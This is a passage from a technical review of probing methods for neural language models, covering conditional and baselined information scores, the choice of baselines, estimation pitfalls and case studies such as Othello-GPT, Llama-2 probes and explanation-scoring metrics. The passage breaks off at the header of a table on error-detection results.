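Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, made the same comparison on seven BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probes were small neural networks with 64 hidden units, trained on 1,000 sentences per language, and they averaged accuracy over ten training runs. They scored tagging separately on words that had their most frequent tag and words that had a different one. They also trained probes to locate each word's grammatical parent and grandparent. The table gives the layer with the highest score, averaged over the seven models.

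| Task | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, word has its most frequent tag | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Tagging, word has another tag | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Conditional scores peak deeper than baselined ones for all four, which supports the 2021 result. The reason is less clear. Unusual tags do not account for the deeper peak in these models, although Hewitt's interpretation of the conditional score for tags as a measure of the ambiguous cases suggests that they should. Conditioning moves the peak by 3.7 layers for usual tags and by 1.5 for unusual ones. In four of the seven models, the conditional score for unusual tags peaks before the score for usual tags. Without Turkish, where unusual tags peak at layer 11, the average peaks are layer 7.0 for unusual tags and 8.0 for usual ones.

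In five of the models, including the English one, the conditional score also falls more steeply in later layers for unusual tags than for usual ones. Part of this difference may arise because layer zero already predicts most of the usual tags, leaving little to gain or lose. Still, it suggests that RoBERTa's flat curve could hide a decline on unusual tags. These tags are rare, so their score could fall while the average over all tokens stayed nearly level. Hewitt and colleagues did not report the two groups separately.

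Kunz and Kuhlmann also replaced layer zero with the previous layer as the baseline:

local score = Acc([φ_ℓ; φ_(ℓ−1)]) − Acc(φ_(ℓ−1)),

where φ_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ. This is similar to cumulative scoring, except that the probe has only one earlier layer. The largest gains came at the very beginning, on average at layer 2.1 for usual tags and at layer 1.3 for unusual ones. The first three layers supplied about three quarters of the total gain for both. The researchers concluded that the features that matter most for these tasks are shallower than the mid-network peaks suggest. With the ordinary baselined score, unusual tags peaked deeper than usual ones in all seven models. But the share of the total gain that came from the first layers did not rank the two kinds of tag, or parents and grandparents, in the same order in every model. The models differ in training data and other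 details as well as language, so the study cannot tell what causes the variation.

The 2021 evidence has other limits. ELMo (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are tiny by current standards, all the text was English, and all the probes were linear. Hewitt and colleagues scored the probes on the development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning, and published one number per layer without confidence intervals or repeated runs. They also did not apply the method to an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM reached 96.3% accuracy by mixing neighbouring words at random, so random weights would probably also add a good deal of information beyond layer zero. A positive conditional score therefore does not establish that a network learned the property in training.

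No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with layer zero as the baseline, on current large language models. The closest study is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear probes recovered the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers and did steadily worse with depth. In DeBERTa-v3-large, their accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Neural probes declined less, so much of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe could not use. Accuracy on inflection stayed at roughly 90–100% throughout.

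Li and Subramani found this pattern in every model they tested. Word identity therefore also becomes harder for linear probes to extract with depth in much larger models, which is what distorted the layer rankings for ELMo and RoBERTa. But Li and Subramani used control tasks and did not condition on layer zero, so the size of the distortion in those models is unknown. It may not be large for every property, since inflection did not become harder to extract with depth.

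Other choices can also change the layer where a property appears to be. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used linear probes to look for 58 psycholinguistic features of words in ten models, and compared three ways of extracting a word's vector from each model, where most earlier work had used only one. If a feature's apparent location depends on the extraction method, it may not be a fact about the network.

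### Usable and used information

The findings so far concern information that a probe can extract from a layer, which the network itself may not use. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, about their own results, that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it.

Hewitt argues that extractable information matters regardless. He imagines a box that solves hard logic puzzles, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. The box answers in two nonsense words, and a coin flip decided which one means "true". The box was never built to communicate with anyone, but an observer who works out the code can solve puzzles that were previously out of reach. Hewitt concludes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", and accepts that by this standard a book has knowledge too.

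His practical argument is that people increasingly use a trained network as a component of something else. They may fine-tune it or feed one of its middle layers into another system, and never look at its original predictions. For them, it is more useful to know what information a layer makes easy to extract than how the network uses that information. For example, systems built on ELMo receive a weighted average of all its layers, including layer zero. Their designers therefore have reason to ask what the contextual layers add to layer zero, which a conditional score measures.

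Critics who want causal evidence reply that a claim about how a network works needs more than this. If a researcher says that BERT tags words in its lower layers and then uses the tags to work out the sentence's structure, the tags must affect what happens later. Testing that requires removing or altering part of the internal state and observing whether the network's output changes. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this with punctuation in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. At each layer, they tested whether the models needed the punctuation tokens to maintain their performance and whether those tokens were enough to preserve it. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in several layers, but the models differed starkly. A probe could not have established necessity or sufficiency, because it doesn't change the network's computation.

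Hewitt agrees that causal work is useful and objects only to the idea that it makes other results worthless. That seems right for someone choosing a layer to build on, but it doesn't justify reading layer rankings as stages of processing. Conditional scores are in one respect less suitable for that reading than ordinary ones. Each RoBERTa layer computes its output from the layer directly below and has no separate copy of layer zero, while the conditional probe has one. The flat conditional curve describes what an outside user with access to both layer zero and the probed layer could extract. The score of the probe on φ(X) alone is a closer guide to what the next layer could extract from its own input, and that score does decline with depth.

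## Choosing the baseline and estimating the score

The choice of B helps define what a conditional score measures, so Garg advises basing it on the scientific question before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single choice is clearly right. For the Othello network, a linear probe on the internal state got 74.5% of the squares right, while Garg's simplest summary of the moves gives 62% and the richest summary without flips gives 80%. The internal state therefore looks informative compared with the simple summary but not compared with the rich one.

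### Word identity, layer zero and the previous layer

When B is word identity, usually encoded as a one-hot vector, the score measures what φ(X) adds beyond the word itself. A probe can use B to learn tag frequencies for each word in its training data, but B doesn't help it tag new words. Part of the score may therefore come from new words that the probe can tag because φ(X) encodes their similarity to training words, even without information from the rest of the sentence.

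Layer zero handles new words better than a one-hot vector does, because similar words tend to have similar vectors. But a linear probe on its 768 numbers has too few weights to record the usual labels of tens of thousands of individual words. A positive score over layer zero may therefore not come from context, since the first layers could compute something from the word alone that a linear probe cannot read from the embedding. To rule this out, a researcher can put both the one-hot vector and layer zero into B.

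When B is the previous layer, as in Kunz and Kuhlmann's study, the score measures what a single layer newly makes usable. With unlimited probes, the score could count only information the layer gathers from other tokens, since the rest of its output is a function of the token's previous vector. With linear probes, it also counts information already in that vector that the layer rearranges into a more readable form.

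### Two shortcuts for the previous layer

In most transformers, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives:

φ_ℓ = φ_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ,

where Δ_ℓ is the update that layer ℓ writes. A linear probe on φ_(ℓ−1) and φ_ℓ can compute the same functions as one on φ_(ℓ−1) and Δ_ℓ. Conditioning on the previous layer therefore measures what the update adds to the vector already there. Two studies from 2026 use simpler measures that can give different answers.

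Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, subtract the previous layer's probe accuracy from each layer's. They studied language models that alternate full attention, which lets a token draw on all earlier tokens, with efficient attention, which takes less computation but covers only a short window or a compressed summary of the past. They placed one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number from the last token's vector. In a model whose efficient layers cover 128 tokens, accuracy at layers 8 to 11 was 33.1%, 76.6%, 61.5% and 75.8%. Accuracy rose at the full-attention layers, 9 and 11, and the researchers concluded that full attention brings in most of the long-range information.

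The difference between adjacent layers is a baselined score with the previous layer as B, so it also subtracts whatever becomes harder to read. The drop of 15.1 points at layer 10 therefore doesn't show that the layer added nothing. The rise of 14.3 points at layer 11 doesn't show that this layer fetched anything new from the text either, because its accuracy is no higher than layer 9's. Layer 11 may have made the number readable again after layer 10 obscured it. Using only layer 10 as the baseline would not settle this, since a linear probe may be unable to read the number there, so B would have to include layer 9 as well. Qiao and colleagues have other evidence for their conclusion. When they limited full attention to about 2,000 tokens, long-range prediction became much worse, while the same limit on the layers that use less compute made little difference.

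Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, instead trained a probe on the update Δ_ℓ alone, reasoning that this removes much of the information present before the layer. The probe predicted the abstract pattern of a word sequence, such as ABBA for "cat dog dog cat". They trained it on sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on another with no words in common, so knowing the words could not help. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

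Probing the update removes the old vector from the probe's input, but the update can still repeat information the old vector contained. The table compares the three measures, in bits, for linear probes in four cases. Y and N are independent coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1. In the last row, the label consists of two such flips, Y₁ and Y₂.

| What the layer does | Vector before | Update | Vector after | Adjacent difference | Probe on the update | Conditional score |
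|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the signal | Y | Y | 2Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Erases the signal | Y | −Y | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removes noise | Y + N | −N | Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Replaces one half of the label with the other | Y₁ | Y₂ − Y₁ | Y₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

A probe on the update gives a full score to a layer that erases the property, because the update has to encode the property to cancel it, but no score to a layer that removes noise. This affects the 2026 result because Zhang and colleagues also found that outer layers tend to reinforce directions already in the vector, while middle layers write more updates that are unrelated to those directions or suppress them. High accuracy in the middle layers could therefore reflect new information about the pattern or the removal of old information. Adding φ_(ℓ−1) to the probe would distinguish the two, but it would double the input size for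 a probe with only 120 training sequences per vocabulary.

### A vacuous text as the baseline

The baseline can also be a text. For example, a researcher may want to know how much a language model's explanation of its answer contributes. If B is only the question, an explanation that merely states the answer scores very well. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a vacuous explanation as the baseline, a sentence that only combines the question with its answer. If the question is where one can keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline states that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A fine-tuned language model writes these sentences.

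Two more fine-tuned language models then act as the probes. The model g′ predicts the answer y from the vacuous sentence b, and the model g predicts it from b together with the explanation r. The score of one explanation is

REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y),

and the average over a test set estimates I_V(R → Y | B), where R is the explanation. Chen and colleagues tested the score on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Human-written explanations averaged 0.79, and explanations that a model wrote after choosing its answer averaged 0.58. Those that it wrote before choosing averaged 0.56. Human judges, who rated 230 questions, ranked the sources of explanations in the same order. Two older metrics based on accuracy reversed the order of the last two, and they also gave high scores to the vacuous sentences.

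The weakness of this baseline is that it contains the answer. A model that could always read the answer from b would leave no uncertainty, and no explanation could then score above zero. REV can therefore reward an explanation only to the extent that g′ fails to do this. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection and show its effect on a set of true-or-false questions:

| Explanation | REV score |
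|---|---|
| Human-written | −0.038 |
| Human-written, plus a statement of the answer | 0.145 |
| Statement of the answer only | 0.147 |
| Vacuous sentence | −0.005 |

A bare statement that the answer is true gets the highest score. This is probably because the vacuous sentence, for example that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, implies the answer without using the word "true", which leaves g′ slightly uncertain. The bare statement removes that uncertainty, while a real explanation supplies facts that g hardly needs. Jiang and colleagues also object that the models in REV are not given the question, which a human judge would read. In their experiment, an explanation that only restated the question scored 0.436.

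Jiang and colleagues' own method, RORA, again uses the question as B and is meant to remove the leaked answer from the explanation. They first train a small model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. A small model cannot follow much reasoning, so its guesses depend mostly on words that give the answer away. They then measure how much each word contributes to the guesses and flag words whose average contribution over the dataset exceeds a threshold.

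A second model then rewrites the flagged passages once for each possible answer, so every explanation has a version that points to "true" and one that points to "false", with the rest of the text nearly unchanged. Jiang and colleagues train the evaluating model on all the versions, always with the correct answer as the label, and add a penalty that is low only if the same model is the best predictor for each version. Words that give away the answer no longer predict it across versions, so the model learns to ignore them. The final score compares this model, on the original explanations, with a model given only the question.

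Deleting the flagged words would be simpler but would leave clues about what was removed. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so a gap there suggests a negation. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models exploit such clues.

On the true-or-false questions, RORA's scores correlated modestly with human ratings of individual explanations (0.36), but much more strongly than REV's (0.05). On the multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers change with every question, both methods ranked human-written explanations far above vacuous ones. Chen and colleagues had thus compared REV with human judges on data where its weakness matters little. RORA also depends on the researcher's choices. In one test, very strong penalties made the model ignore the useful parts of the explanations too, and all scores fell towards zero.

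### Why estimates break the guarantees

With ideal probes, the conditional score is never below zero or below the baselined score. Published estimates fall below both limits by small amounts, such as 0.01 bits for sentiment in ELMo and 0.1 points for the Othello network. Garg reports another case in a small transformer that combines the results of simulated scientific studies. A linear probe on its last layer predicts the studies' total precision with an R² of 0.60. Adding the baseline, a summary of the studies' sampling variances, lowers the R² to 0.59.

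Trained probes fall short of the best function in V. Write ε for a probe's excess loss, meaning its expected loss minus the V-entropy, which is never negative. Apart from noise in the held-out data,

estimated conditional score = I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) + ε_B − ε_(B,φ)

estimated baselined score = I_V(φ(X) → Y) − I_V(B → Y) + ε_B − ε_φ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the information lost from the baseline plus ε_φ − ε_(B,φ). The conditional estimate therefore falls below the baselined one when the excess loss of the probe on both inputs exceeds that of the probe on φ(X) alone by more than the information lost. This happens most easily when little is lost, as with sentiment in ELMo. In Garg's transformer, the baseline explains only 1% of the variance, so almost no information could be lost.

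The main cause of extra excess loss is the size of the input. For an ordinary least-squares probe with p normally distributed inputs and n training examples, the expected squared error on new examples is

σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)),

where σ² is the error of the best linear probe (ignoring the intercept). Suppose that B and φ(X) have 768 numbers each, that B explains half the variance of Y, and that φ(X) is pure noise. With 10,000 examples, the probe on B reaches an R² of 0.458 and the probe on both reaches 0.409. The conditional score is −0.05, although the true value is zero. With 100,000 examples it is −0.004.

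The zeros in [B; 0] give the two probes the same number of weights, but they do not correct for this, because weights on zeros never affect a prediction. The baseline probe still overfits like a probe with 768 inputs. The problem is worse for sentence-level properties than for word-level ones, because a twenty-word sentence provides twenty examples for tagging but only one for sentiment.

A ridge penalty reduces overfitting by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, but the same multiple applies to both parts of the input. If φ(X) is mostly noise, a penalty strong enough to keep its weights small also shrinks the useful weights on B. This is worse when B is on a smaller scale than φ(X). If the numbers in B are ten times smaller, their weights must be ten times larger to have the same effect, so their penalty is a hundred times larger. In gradient descent, the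 probe's predictions also respond to B a hundred times more slowly.

Training may also stop before the probe reaches the lowest loss. Hewitt and colleagues halved the learning rate after every pass over the data that did not produce a new lowest validation loss. If the rate falls too early, a wide probe can stop short of its optimum. Hewitt and colleagues argue that probe training only approximates the infimum in the definition, so V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs. That is correct for the definition, but an estimate from limited data still depends on that number.

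### Making the estimate more reliable

Researchers can remove differences in scale by subtracting each input's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Garg does this for linear probes, then chooses among 21 penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴. Garg trains every probe on one set of examples, selects settings on a second and scores the result once on a third. Both probes need equally careful tuning, because tuning only the larger one would inflate the conditional score.

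Both probes must also come from the same family. On the richest summary of the Othello moves, the best of Garg's linear and non-linear probes reaches about 80%, while the linear probe on the summary and the internal state together reaches 76.7%. Subtracting the first score from the second would give about −3 points instead of −0.1, mostly because the probe types differ.

To check for overfitting, a researcher can replace the zeros with φ(X) from another, randomly chosen token. These shuffled vectors are as long and as varied as the real ones but unrelated to the label, so an ideal probe would gain nothing from them. Adding them to B causes roughly as much overfitting as adding the real vectors.

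Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much the score depends on chance. For a linear probe, log loss is convex, so every run on the same data should reach the same lowest loss, and a large spread is a sign of unfinished training. In Garg's example, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.04 for both R² values, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful.

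A small held-out set adds uncertainty that varying the seed doesn't capture. Both probes score the same held-out examples, so the researcher can subtract their losses example by example and compute a confidence interval for the score, which is the average difference. Suppose there are 900 sentences, each probe's loss has a standard deviation of 0.7 bits across sentences, and the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.15 bits. The standard error is 0.023 bits for either probe's average loss but only 0.005 bits for the score. For word-level properties, the interval should come from resampling whole sentences, because words in the same sentence are not independent. Garg resamples whole Othello games for the same reason.

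Published results should keep negative estimates, as Garg does with negative R² values. Raising them to zero would make the average over many layers or properties too high, and readers could no longer tell how large the errors are.

### Regressing the baseline out of the representation

An alternative to concatenation is to remove B from φ(X) first. The researcher fits a linear regression that predicts every number in φ(X) from B, and keeps the residual

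φ̃ = φ(X) − (MB + m),

where M and m are the fitted coefficients. The researcher then trains a probe on φ̃ alone and takes its performance as the contribution of φ(X) beyond B.

For ordinary least squares, this gives exactly the same answer as concatenation on the training data. A linear probe on [B; φ̃] can compute the same functions as one on [B; φ(X)], because φ̃ is φ(X) minus a linear function of B. The residual is uncorrelated with B, so the best prediction from both splits into one part from B and one from φ̃, and the variances of uncorrelated parts add up. Therefore

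R²(B, φ(X)) = R²(B) + R²(φ̃),

and R²(φ̃) equals the gain in R². This is a form of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem from econometrics.

The equality fails for log loss. The earlier corpus of "record" and "walk", in which each word has its rarer tag 10% of the time, is an example. Y is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, B is the word, and φ(X) equals Y. The regression subtracts each word's average, which is +0.8 for "record" and −0.8 for "walk".

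| Word | Tag | Share of tokens | φ(X) | φ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| record | noun | 45% | +1 | +0.2 |
| record | verb | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| walk | noun | 5% | +1 | +1.8 |
| walk | verb | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

With least squares, B explains 64% of the variance of Y and φ̃ explains the remaining 36%, as the theorem requires. With log loss, φ(X) removes the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain once the word is known, so the conditional score is 0.47. But φ̃ is positive for every noun and negative for every verb, so a linear probe on φ̃ alone removes the full 1 bit. The regression removes the correlation with the word but not the information that the word provides about the tag. With log loss, the probe therefore has to include B, and concatenating B with φ̃ gives the same score as concatenating it with φ(X).

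Even for R², the equality is exact only on the data used to fit the regression. On held-out data, B and φ̃ are slightly correlated, so R²(φ̃) only approximates the gain. To get the exact gain, the researcher can apply the training-set regression to the held-out vectors and add the predictions from B and φ̃, since their sum equals the concatenated probe's predictions. A ridge penalty breaks the equality on the training data too, because the shrunken coefficients leave some of B in the residual.

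Regressing B out of Y but not out of φ(X) can understate the gain. In the noisy sum, φ(X) is Y plus an unrelated coin flip B. Removing B from Y changes nothing, so a probe on φ(X) still explains only half the variance in Y. Removing B from φ(X) leaves Y itself, and the probe then explains all the variance.

Neuroscientists use both methods to predict brain recordings from features of what a person hears or reads. In variance partitioning, they fit one model on each of two feature sets and one on both, and calculate

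unique to φ(X) = R²(B, φ(X)) − R²(B)

shared = R²(B) + R²(φ(X)) − R²(B, φ(X)).

The unique part is the conditional score measured in R². The shared part can be negative, which makes its name misleading. For the noisy sum it is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because the two inputs together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. Other studies regress the vectors of individual words out of a language model's contextual vectors and test whether the residuals still predict activity in a given part of the brain.

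## Measuring what a language model's hidden states add to its text

The experiments with layer zero as the baseline mostly concern individual words, while research on current language models more often concerns whole prompts and answers. Researchers train probes on a model's hidden states (the representations in its layers) and report that the probes can predict whether a statement is true, how old the user is, or whether the model's answer will be wrong. A classifier given only the text might predict these properties equally well, so the baseline has to come from the text too.

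Some researchers build B from the prompt, for example by counting its words and short sequences of letters. Others build it from the model's output, meaning the answer it wrote and the probabilities it assigned to the tokens. Most commercial systems don't give users access to hidden states, and a conditional score with an output baseline estimates how much that access would add.

The result can depend on whether the baseline is the prompt or the model's output. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, so the hidden states could add a lot to the answers. Classifiers that only counted word sequences also separated the texts well, so the hidden states could add much less to the text.

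A prompt baseline has to be limited in some way, because with ideal probes and the whole prompt as B, every conditional score would be zero. Garg notes that even a place name's letter counts hold, in principle, the same information as the name. But a classifier trained on a few thousand names cannot work out where an unfamiliar town is, while a language model may have read about it. The hidden states' score over such a baseline therefore reflects knowledge from the model's training as well as any computation on the prompt.

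### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe's R² of 0.6 is impressive if the baseline reaches 0.1 and nobody could do better than 0.6 from the full input. It is less impressive if the baseline reaches 0.5 and the full input allows 0.7. Garg therefore places every score between two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor can reach from B, and the ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor can reach from the full input X. The gap between them is the headroom:

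headroom = ceiling − floor.

Dividing by the headroom turns the two familiar scores into shares:

normalised baselined score = (R²(φ(X)) − floor) / headroom

normalised conditional score = (R²(B, φ(X)) − floor) / headroom.

The normalised baselined score is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1 in the first case above and (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5 in the second. With ideal probes, the normalised conditional score is at least as high as the baselined one, and it never exceeds 1 because B and φ(X) are both functions of X. The difference between the two scores is the information lost from the baseline, divided by the headroom. For labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

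Headroom shrinks when the property hardly depends on anything outside B, which raises the floor, or when it depends on something else that the input reveals little about, which lowers the ceiling.

### A gain that halves when the data change

Garg tested this on the small transformer that combines simulated scientific studies. Each example contains 32 studies of one effect, and each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the study's size and noisiness. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that is not in the transformer's input. The property Y is the logarithm of the total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

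The baseline B consists of the sampling variances, and the full input adds the reported estimates. Only the spread of the estimates gives evidence about τ², so a representation can predict τ² better than the baseline only if the network has extracted information about τ² from that spread.

After training, Garg also ran the transformer on a different mix of studies, in which sampling error was the main source of variation. The median share of a study's variance due to sampling error rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The table gives results for the largest transformer's last layer, averaged over five training runs. All the probes are linear.

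| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| R² from the hidden state | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R² from the baseline and the hidden state | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Normalised conditional score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the shifted data, the conditional gain roughly halves, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also halves, and the hidden state still supplies 95% of it. The smaller gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformer's representation is much worse there. Probes for τ² itself gave the same pattern, with the gain falling from 0.64 to 0.34 and the share of headroom from 97% to 95%.

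Without normalisation, a conditional score depends on the headroom, which is how much the baseline left to gain. This does not affect the ranking when researchers compare layers of one network on the same data, as Hewitt and colleagues did, because every layer has the same headroom. It matters for comparisons between datasets, properties or models with different baselines. For a score in bits, the headroom is H_V(Y|B) if the full input determines the label. Layer 0 of RoBERTa leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty about the coarse part-of-speech tags, and layer 4 removes 0.226 of those bits, or 67%. The percentage is easier to compare with results for another property than the number of bits is.

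The 95% figure has its own weakness because it relies on an estimated ceiling. Garg estimated the ceiling by training a linear probe on a list of numbers computed from the full input, including a standard statistical estimate of τ². Because the data are simulated, Garg could also calculate the true reference points. The true ceiling is 0.82 on the familiar data and 0.47 on the shifted data, and the true headroom falls from 0.81 to 0.37, mostly because the ceiling drops. Measured against these values, the best probe on the hidden state alone recovers 78% of the headroom on the familiar data and 82% on the shifted data. These two figures compare separate probes, but they support the same conclusion that the share did not fall, although it was never as high as 95%.

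An estimated ceiling for linear probes is not a true upper limit either. In the two-coin-flip example, the estimated ceiling would be zero, but a layer that had computed whether the flips agree would exceed it. Garg's list of precomputed statistics makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

A stable share also does not mean that the transformer performed as well on the shifted data. On the familiar data, its error in estimating the effect was 1.03 times that of a reference estimator given the true τ², but on the shifted data it was 2.08 times. Some of this gap may arise because the shifted data provide less information about τ².

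### Two ways to label an Othello board

Garg's other conditional results are for Othello-GPT. As an earlier section described, a linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty gains nothing from the hidden state once it is given where the players placed their discs. Garg repeated the test with each disc labelled "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

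| Labels | Placements | Hidden state | Both | Conditional gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 18.0 | 94% |

The ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. In the first row, the share is slightly positive although the gain is slightly negative, because Garg measured them from different floors. One floor comes from a single linear classifier for all squares (76.2%) and the other from a separate classifier for each square (76.8%). Both the share and the gain are close to zero.

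With the same network and games, the hidden states give a linear probe almost nothing when the labels are disc colours and nearly everything when the labels are relative to the player to move. "Mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move, so a disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute. A non-linear probe on the hidden state alone reaches 89% on the colours, against 80% for the best classifier on the placements. The network therefore does keep track of the flipped discs, and the score of −0.1 reflects a limit of linear probes.

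### Published claims against the wording of the text

Garg also revisited several well-known claims about Llama-2 models more simply, by training classifiers on the wording of the text and comparing their scores with the original researchers' published probe scores. No probe received both the wording and the hidden states, so none of the results in the next table is a conditional score. The figures for places are R² and the others are accuracies. Where two figures appear, the first is for the smaller Llama-2 model.

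| Property | Wording alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

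For places around the world, spelling accounts for a good part of the score, but the probes recover 70% and 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained. Within New York City, names often include a borough or a street number, and the wording alone can account for the published scores.

The truth datasets consist of true and false statements on subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. Wording barely helps predict the labels in most of them, but it predicts 99% of the labels for statements that one number is larger than another, and 97% for statements that one is smaller. Training and testing a probe on such statements therefore shows little about whether it detects truth. Testing it on a different subject is more informative, because cues in the wording rarely carry over. Garg's wording classifier, trained on the number comparisons, scored at chance on Spanish–English translations,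 while the published probes reached 97%.

A cue can also indicate the opposite answer in the test data. A large first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so a wording classifier trained on one kind and tested on the other got every answer wrong. On the same test, the smaller Llama-2 model's probe got 7% right and the larger model's got 55%. Garg does not calculate a share of the headroom in such cases, because a floor far below chance is not a sensible starting point.

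The claim about users is that Llama-2-Chat's hidden states represent the person it is talking to. The original researchers trained one set of probes to read the user's attributes after a question about the user, and another set to steer the model. The reading probes scored 94–98% and the steering probes 91–96%, while Garg's wording classifier scored 92–98%. The scores of all four reading probes are within the uncertainty of the wording classifier's score, and those of all four steering probes are below it.

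The way the conversations were made explains much of this. Language models wrote them while playing users with a given age, gender or status, so the label was in the text by design. Part of the cue is the writing style of the model that produced them. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 76–90%. Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the model represents its user.

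The normalised scores are erratic because there is so little room to improve on the wording classifier. For education, the reading probe scores one point below that classifier, which gives a normalised score of −0.24, and the steering probe scores four points below, which gives −1.17. Garg therefore compares raw accuracies in such cases. The ceiling for these studies is unknown, because predicting whether a statement is true takes knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which makes positive shares too small. A better wording classifier would raise the floor and lower the shares further, so the shares are only approximate.

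Equal scores from separate probes also don't show whether the hidden states add anything to the text. The wording classifier and the gender probe may make mistakes on different conversations, in which case a probe with both inputs could gain up to eight points. For age, it could gain at most two. The possible gain is much larger for New York City, where wording explains a third of the variance. Training one more probe per property, on both inputs, would settle these cases.

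A clearly positive difference is more informative, because with ideal probes the conditional gain is at least as large as the difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared hidden-state probes with the best of four classifiers on the question's text. The task was to predict whether a model would refuse or make something up on questions it did not answer correctly. The hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B.

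In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct, the hidden-state probe beat the best text classifier by at most 3.0 points, and on obscure questions it scored 2.5 points lower. Kazei warns that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers while the text's score is the best of four classifiers, so even a useless hidden state would show a small advantage on average.

### Detecting errors with and without hidden states

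In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked how much hidden states improve a detector of wrong answers that already uses everything else available when the model responds. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks.

In the open recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry does not count. The other task uses four-option multiple-choice questions. Qwen made errors in 8% of 8,664 open answers and 18% of 1,750 multiple-choice answers.

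The baseline combines five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifiers or the chosen letter
- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
- the prompt.

Li and colleagues combined all this with the hidden states by stacking rather than concatenation. They first trained one logistic regression per block to turn that block into a single error score, then trained a second logistic regression to predict errors from the five scores. They trained the second model on scores for answers that the first-step models had not seen, so that it would not rely on a first-step model that had merely memorised its training examples. The detector with hidden states has a sixth score, from a logistic regression on one layer's vector, and is otherwise identical.

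Stacking largely avoids the overfitting that comes with wide inputs, since the second model has only one extra weight. However, it can only add finished scores together, so a stacked gain can miss information that the hidden states provide only in combination with the baseline. In the noisy sum, where φ(X) is Y plus an unrelated coin flip B, a model trained on B alone gives every example the same score. The second model therefore cannot subtract B from φ(X), and the measured gain is 0.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probe on the concatenation.

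The performance measure is again AUROC, which here is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the detector ranks the wrong answer as more suspicious. In the table, "room" is a perfect score of 1 minus the baseline's AUROC.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Gain as share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
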